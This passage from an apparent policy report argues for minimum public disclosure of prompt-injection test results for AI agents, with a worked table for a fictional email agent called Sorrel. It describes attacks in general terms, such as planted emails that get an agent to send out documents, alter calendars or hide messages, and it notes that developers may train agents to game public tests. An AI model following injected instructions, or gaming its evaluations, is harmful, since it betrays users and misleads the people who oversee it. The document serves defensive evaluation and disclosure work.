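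California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to publish a report with each new one. The largest developers must also publish a safety framework and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A hijacked inbox would fall far below that threshold, so a developer could comply without mentioning prompt injection.

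### Guidance and pledges

Voluntary guidance is more specific. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) lists indirect prompt injection among the risks that distinguish AI from other software. The government intends the code to help create a global standard for baseline security.

CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, published the post *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* in January 2025. It recommends that testers adapt attacks to the model they are testing, try each attack several times, and report results for individual tasks as well as averages. A developer that followed this advice would have most of the results a customer needs, but the post doesn't oblige anyone to publish them.

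*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes that outside researchers report AI flaws on a standard form, and that developers accept a wide range of reports and protect good-faith researchers from legal action. It also proposes a coordination centre that would pass a report to every developer it might concern. This would be particularly useful for prompt injection, because an attack that works on one model often works on others.

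In September 2026, Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI said it would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. Later that month, the Associated Press reported that the heads of six technology companies had signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee.

These pledges could improve the evidence about agents. An evaluator inside a company could check whether it had run five injection tests and published only the best three. But the pledges are about who may inspect the company, so an auditor could examine an attack success rate that customers never see.

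### Reasons to withhold information

Developers have good reasons to keep working attacks private, but much weaker reasons to withhold aggregate results, such as the share of scenarios in which attacks succeeded.

A published attack gives criminals text they can copy. With ordinary software, most of this danger passes once users install the patch. But after one developer blocks a prompt injection, it may still work on other developers' agents, and a reworded version may still work on that developer's own agent, so a single developer's fix is not enough to make publication safe.

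Even confidential collections of flaws are risky. cyberresilienceact.eu's *A Newly Adopted Delegated Act Lets Authorities Hit Pause on Vulnerability Disclosure* calls the EU's new register of exploited and often unpatched flaws an "extraordinary target". Authorities may therefore delay sharing a report with one another when wider circulation would be dangerous.

An aggregate result helps an attacker far less. Someone who reads that 8% of email scenarios are vulnerable still has to write an email that works. A breakdown by surface might show them where to start, but they could easily learn this with an automated search.

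Whether to publish descriptions of attack techniques is harder to judge. If a developer reveals that planted text can imitate an agent's reasoning, other developers can test their own agents against it, but attackers can try it too. A sensible compromise is for the developer to publish a general description after reducing the risk, and to share the exact text only with affected developers and government institutes.

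Developers can also object that disclosure penalises those who are candid, and point to the 31.5% headline about Anthropic. This objection applies mainly to voluntary disclosure. If every developer had to meet a common minimum, journalists could find a worst figure for each of them. Lawmakers have already accepted part of the objection. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, reporting a flaw does not in itself increase a company's liability. A similar rule for test results would make publishing them less risky for developers.

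Another objection to publishing scores is that developers will train their agents to pass whatever test the public watches. Test scenarios should therefore be kept private and renewed regularly, but a developer can still publish the score and describe the attacker, the number of attempts and the kinds of harm tested without revealing the scenarios. Because a developer could still train on similar material, customers also need to know how much the test overlaps with training.

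Developers can justify withholding the design of a detector, the attacks used in training and the internals of an automated attacker as trade secrets, but not how often attacks succeeded. OpenAI published a step-by-step account of how it trains GPT-Red while keeping the attacker itself private, which suggests that developers can explain much of their method without revealing much that is commercially valuable.

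### A minimum disclosure

VentureBeat advises companies to ask for the attack success rate on the surface they will use, with and without safeguards, and to get written confirmation of which rate applies to them. The confirmation matters because some safeguards, such as Anthropic's browser safeguards, aren't included when a customer uses the model through the API. VentureBeat also advises companies to require tests by an adaptive attacker and by someone outside the company.

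This is a good start, but a buyer should also ask how the test overlaps with training, how much the safeguards reduce the agent's usefulness, and what the developer does with reports of flaws. The table gives a fuller set of minimum disclosures, filled in for a fictional product called Sorrel. Sorrel is an installed agent that reads and answers office email. Its developer has 80 employees and uses another company's model.

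| What to disclose | Entry for Sorrel |
|---|---|
| Version and default settings | Version 4.2, released 2 November 2026. Detector on. Asks before sending anything outside the company, but not before changing the calendar or marking email as read |
| Surface and threat model | Email. The attacker sends one message, knows the user's address and cannot see the mailbox. 60 scenarios: 20 each for sending out a document, changing the calendar and hiding an email from the user |
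| Attacker and budget | A program that revises its attacks after seeing the agent's actions, with 50 attempts per scenario, run separately with safeguards off and on |
| Results without safeguards | 96 of 3,000 attempts succeeded (3.2%), with a success in 18 of 60 scenarios (30%) |
| Results with default safeguards | 12 of 3,000 attempts succeeded (0.4%), with a success in 5 of 60 scenarios (8.3%): none for documents, 2 for the calendar, 3 for hidden emails. In 9 other attempts, Sorrel asked the user to approve a hostile message, which counted as a failed attack |
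| Overlap with training | 24 of the 60 scenarios came from an earlier test whose attacks the developer used to train the detector. All 5 scenarios with a success were among the other 36. The model's maker does not say what it trained on |
| Cost to usefulness | Ordinary tasks completed: 364 of 400 without safeguards (91%), 352 with them (88%). Requests emailed by colleagues: 42 of 50 without (84%), 37 with them (74%) |
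| Who ran the test | The developer. Two paid outsiders also spent 40 hours each on 15 of the scenarios with safeguards on. They succeeded in 4, including 2 that the program had not broken |
| Reports in the past 12 months | 84 received: 18 accepted, 7 rejected because the attack worked less than half the time, 21 duplicates, 38 invalid. 15 fixed, in a median of 16 days and at most 97; 3 still open, the oldest for 41 days |
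| Advisories for serious flaws | One. A sender could read calendar entries between 3 March and 9 June 2026. Logs for the last 60 days of that period show no theft |

Sorrel's developer could truthfully advertise that its agent blocks 99.6% of attacks. The rest of the table would help a buyer decide how far to rely on that figure.

The results depend on what the attacker wants. No attack got Sorrel to send out a document, but this is partly because the testers assumed that users would refuse every hostile message they were asked to approve. If users had approved all nine, successful attempts would have risen from 12 to 21. Twenty scenarios is also a small sample, and zero successes is compatible with a true rate as high as 14%. Sorrel is more clearly vulnerable to attacks that hide emails from the user, which succeeded in three of 20 scenarios. A company that relies on Sorrel to point out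 urgent messages might want to switch off its ability to mark messages as read.

The scenario-level rate of 8.3% looks too favourable because the detector had been trained on attacks on 24 of the 60 scenarios, and the program broke none of those. It broke five of the 36 new ones, or 14%, which is a better guide to how Sorrel will handle situations its developer has not anticipated. The outside testers also found two vulnerable scenarios that the program had missed, bringing the known total to seven.

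The safeguards barely affected ordinary tasks, but with them Sorrel completed noticeably fewer of the requests that colleagues sent by email. An average across all tasks would hide this drop. An office that handles much of its work by email might prefer a different balance between safeguards and usefulness.

The bounty figures include seven attacks that worked, but too rarely to meet the same threshold OpenAI uses. They also show that three accepted flaws are still open, but not how to exploit them. A customer can ask whether to restrict the agent until those flaws are fixed.

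The developer admits in the advisory that it has no logs for the first 38 days of the calendar flaw. A customer with sensitive appointments in that period would have to assume someone might have read them.

Developers also need to update their disclosure as the product changes. Rerunning every test after each small update would be excessive, but some changes plainly call for new tests. For comparison, Addleshaw Goddard says that under the Commission's guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act, even a security update may count as a substantial modification if it creates risks that the original assessment did not foresee, for instance by adding a new way for outsiders to reach the product. If Sorrel's next version could also read a public chat channel, its email test results would no longer cover the whole agent. A new underlying model or a new default permission would be an equally good reason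 to test again.

### What no developer can provide

Customers can reasonably expect firm promises about particular limits that ordinary code enforces. For example, Sorrel's developer could promise that the agent cannot send a document outside the company until someone clicks a button. The developer would need to test the code that enforces this limit, but not predict how the model responds to every possible email. Customers can't reasonably expect a guarantee that an agent will resist every prompt injection, because no developer knows how to provide one for a model that reads untrusted text and acts on it.

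They also can't expect one number that compares all products. A rate for reading email and a rate for writing code describe different tasks, attackers and harms, and combining them would require someone to decide how many deleted files are as bad as a stolen document. VentureBeat notes that there is no industry standard yet for measuring even a single surface. Where a shared benchmark exists, developers should publish their scores on it, because it can compare models under the same conditions. But it can't replace a test of the finished product, with its own permissions and safeguards.

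Developers also should not have to publish working attacks on flaws they have not yet fixed. Even for fixed flaws, the Cyber Resilience Act lets manufacturers delay publication until users have had the chance to install the update, if they can justify the delay. For unfixed flaws, a developer can publish how many there are, how old they are and what customers can do to limit the damage. If a flaw is in another company's component, rules in the Act that take effect later will also require the manufacturer to inform whoever maintains the component.

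### Smaller developers

A company with five employees can't run a contest or train its own automated attacker. The Cyber Resilience Act makes some allowance for size by exempting small companies from fines for missing the 24-hour deadline. According to Orrick, how often a manufacturer must test under the guidance depends on the product's risk.

The minimum disclosure could scale similarly. A very small developer could state which model and version it uses, what its agent may do by default, and where to report a flaw. It could then link to the model maker's results and run a small test of its own set-up, perhaps 20 scenarios with ten attempts at each. Google's attacks on Gemini 2.0 Flash each cost under $10 to develop. At that price, attacks for 20 scenarios would cost under $200, although a stronger model would cost more to attack and staff would still have to build the scenarios.

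A company the size of the one in the Sorrel example could reasonably provide the full table for its main surface. The largest developers should provide it for every surface they sell, and run each new test on the previous model too. They should also give smaller companies enough detail to build on, because a company that uses someone else's model usually can't find out what the model was trained on.

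However, a developer's number of employees is a poor measure of how much damage its agent could do. Cline was a much smaller company than OpenAI or Google, but it had millions of installs. A developer whose agent has wide permissions and many users should do more testing than its size would suggest.

Some duties cost very little money. Every developer can read the reports it receives, warn users about serious flaws and say what it has not tested. Once Cline acted on Khan's report, it removed the vulnerable agent in only half an hour.
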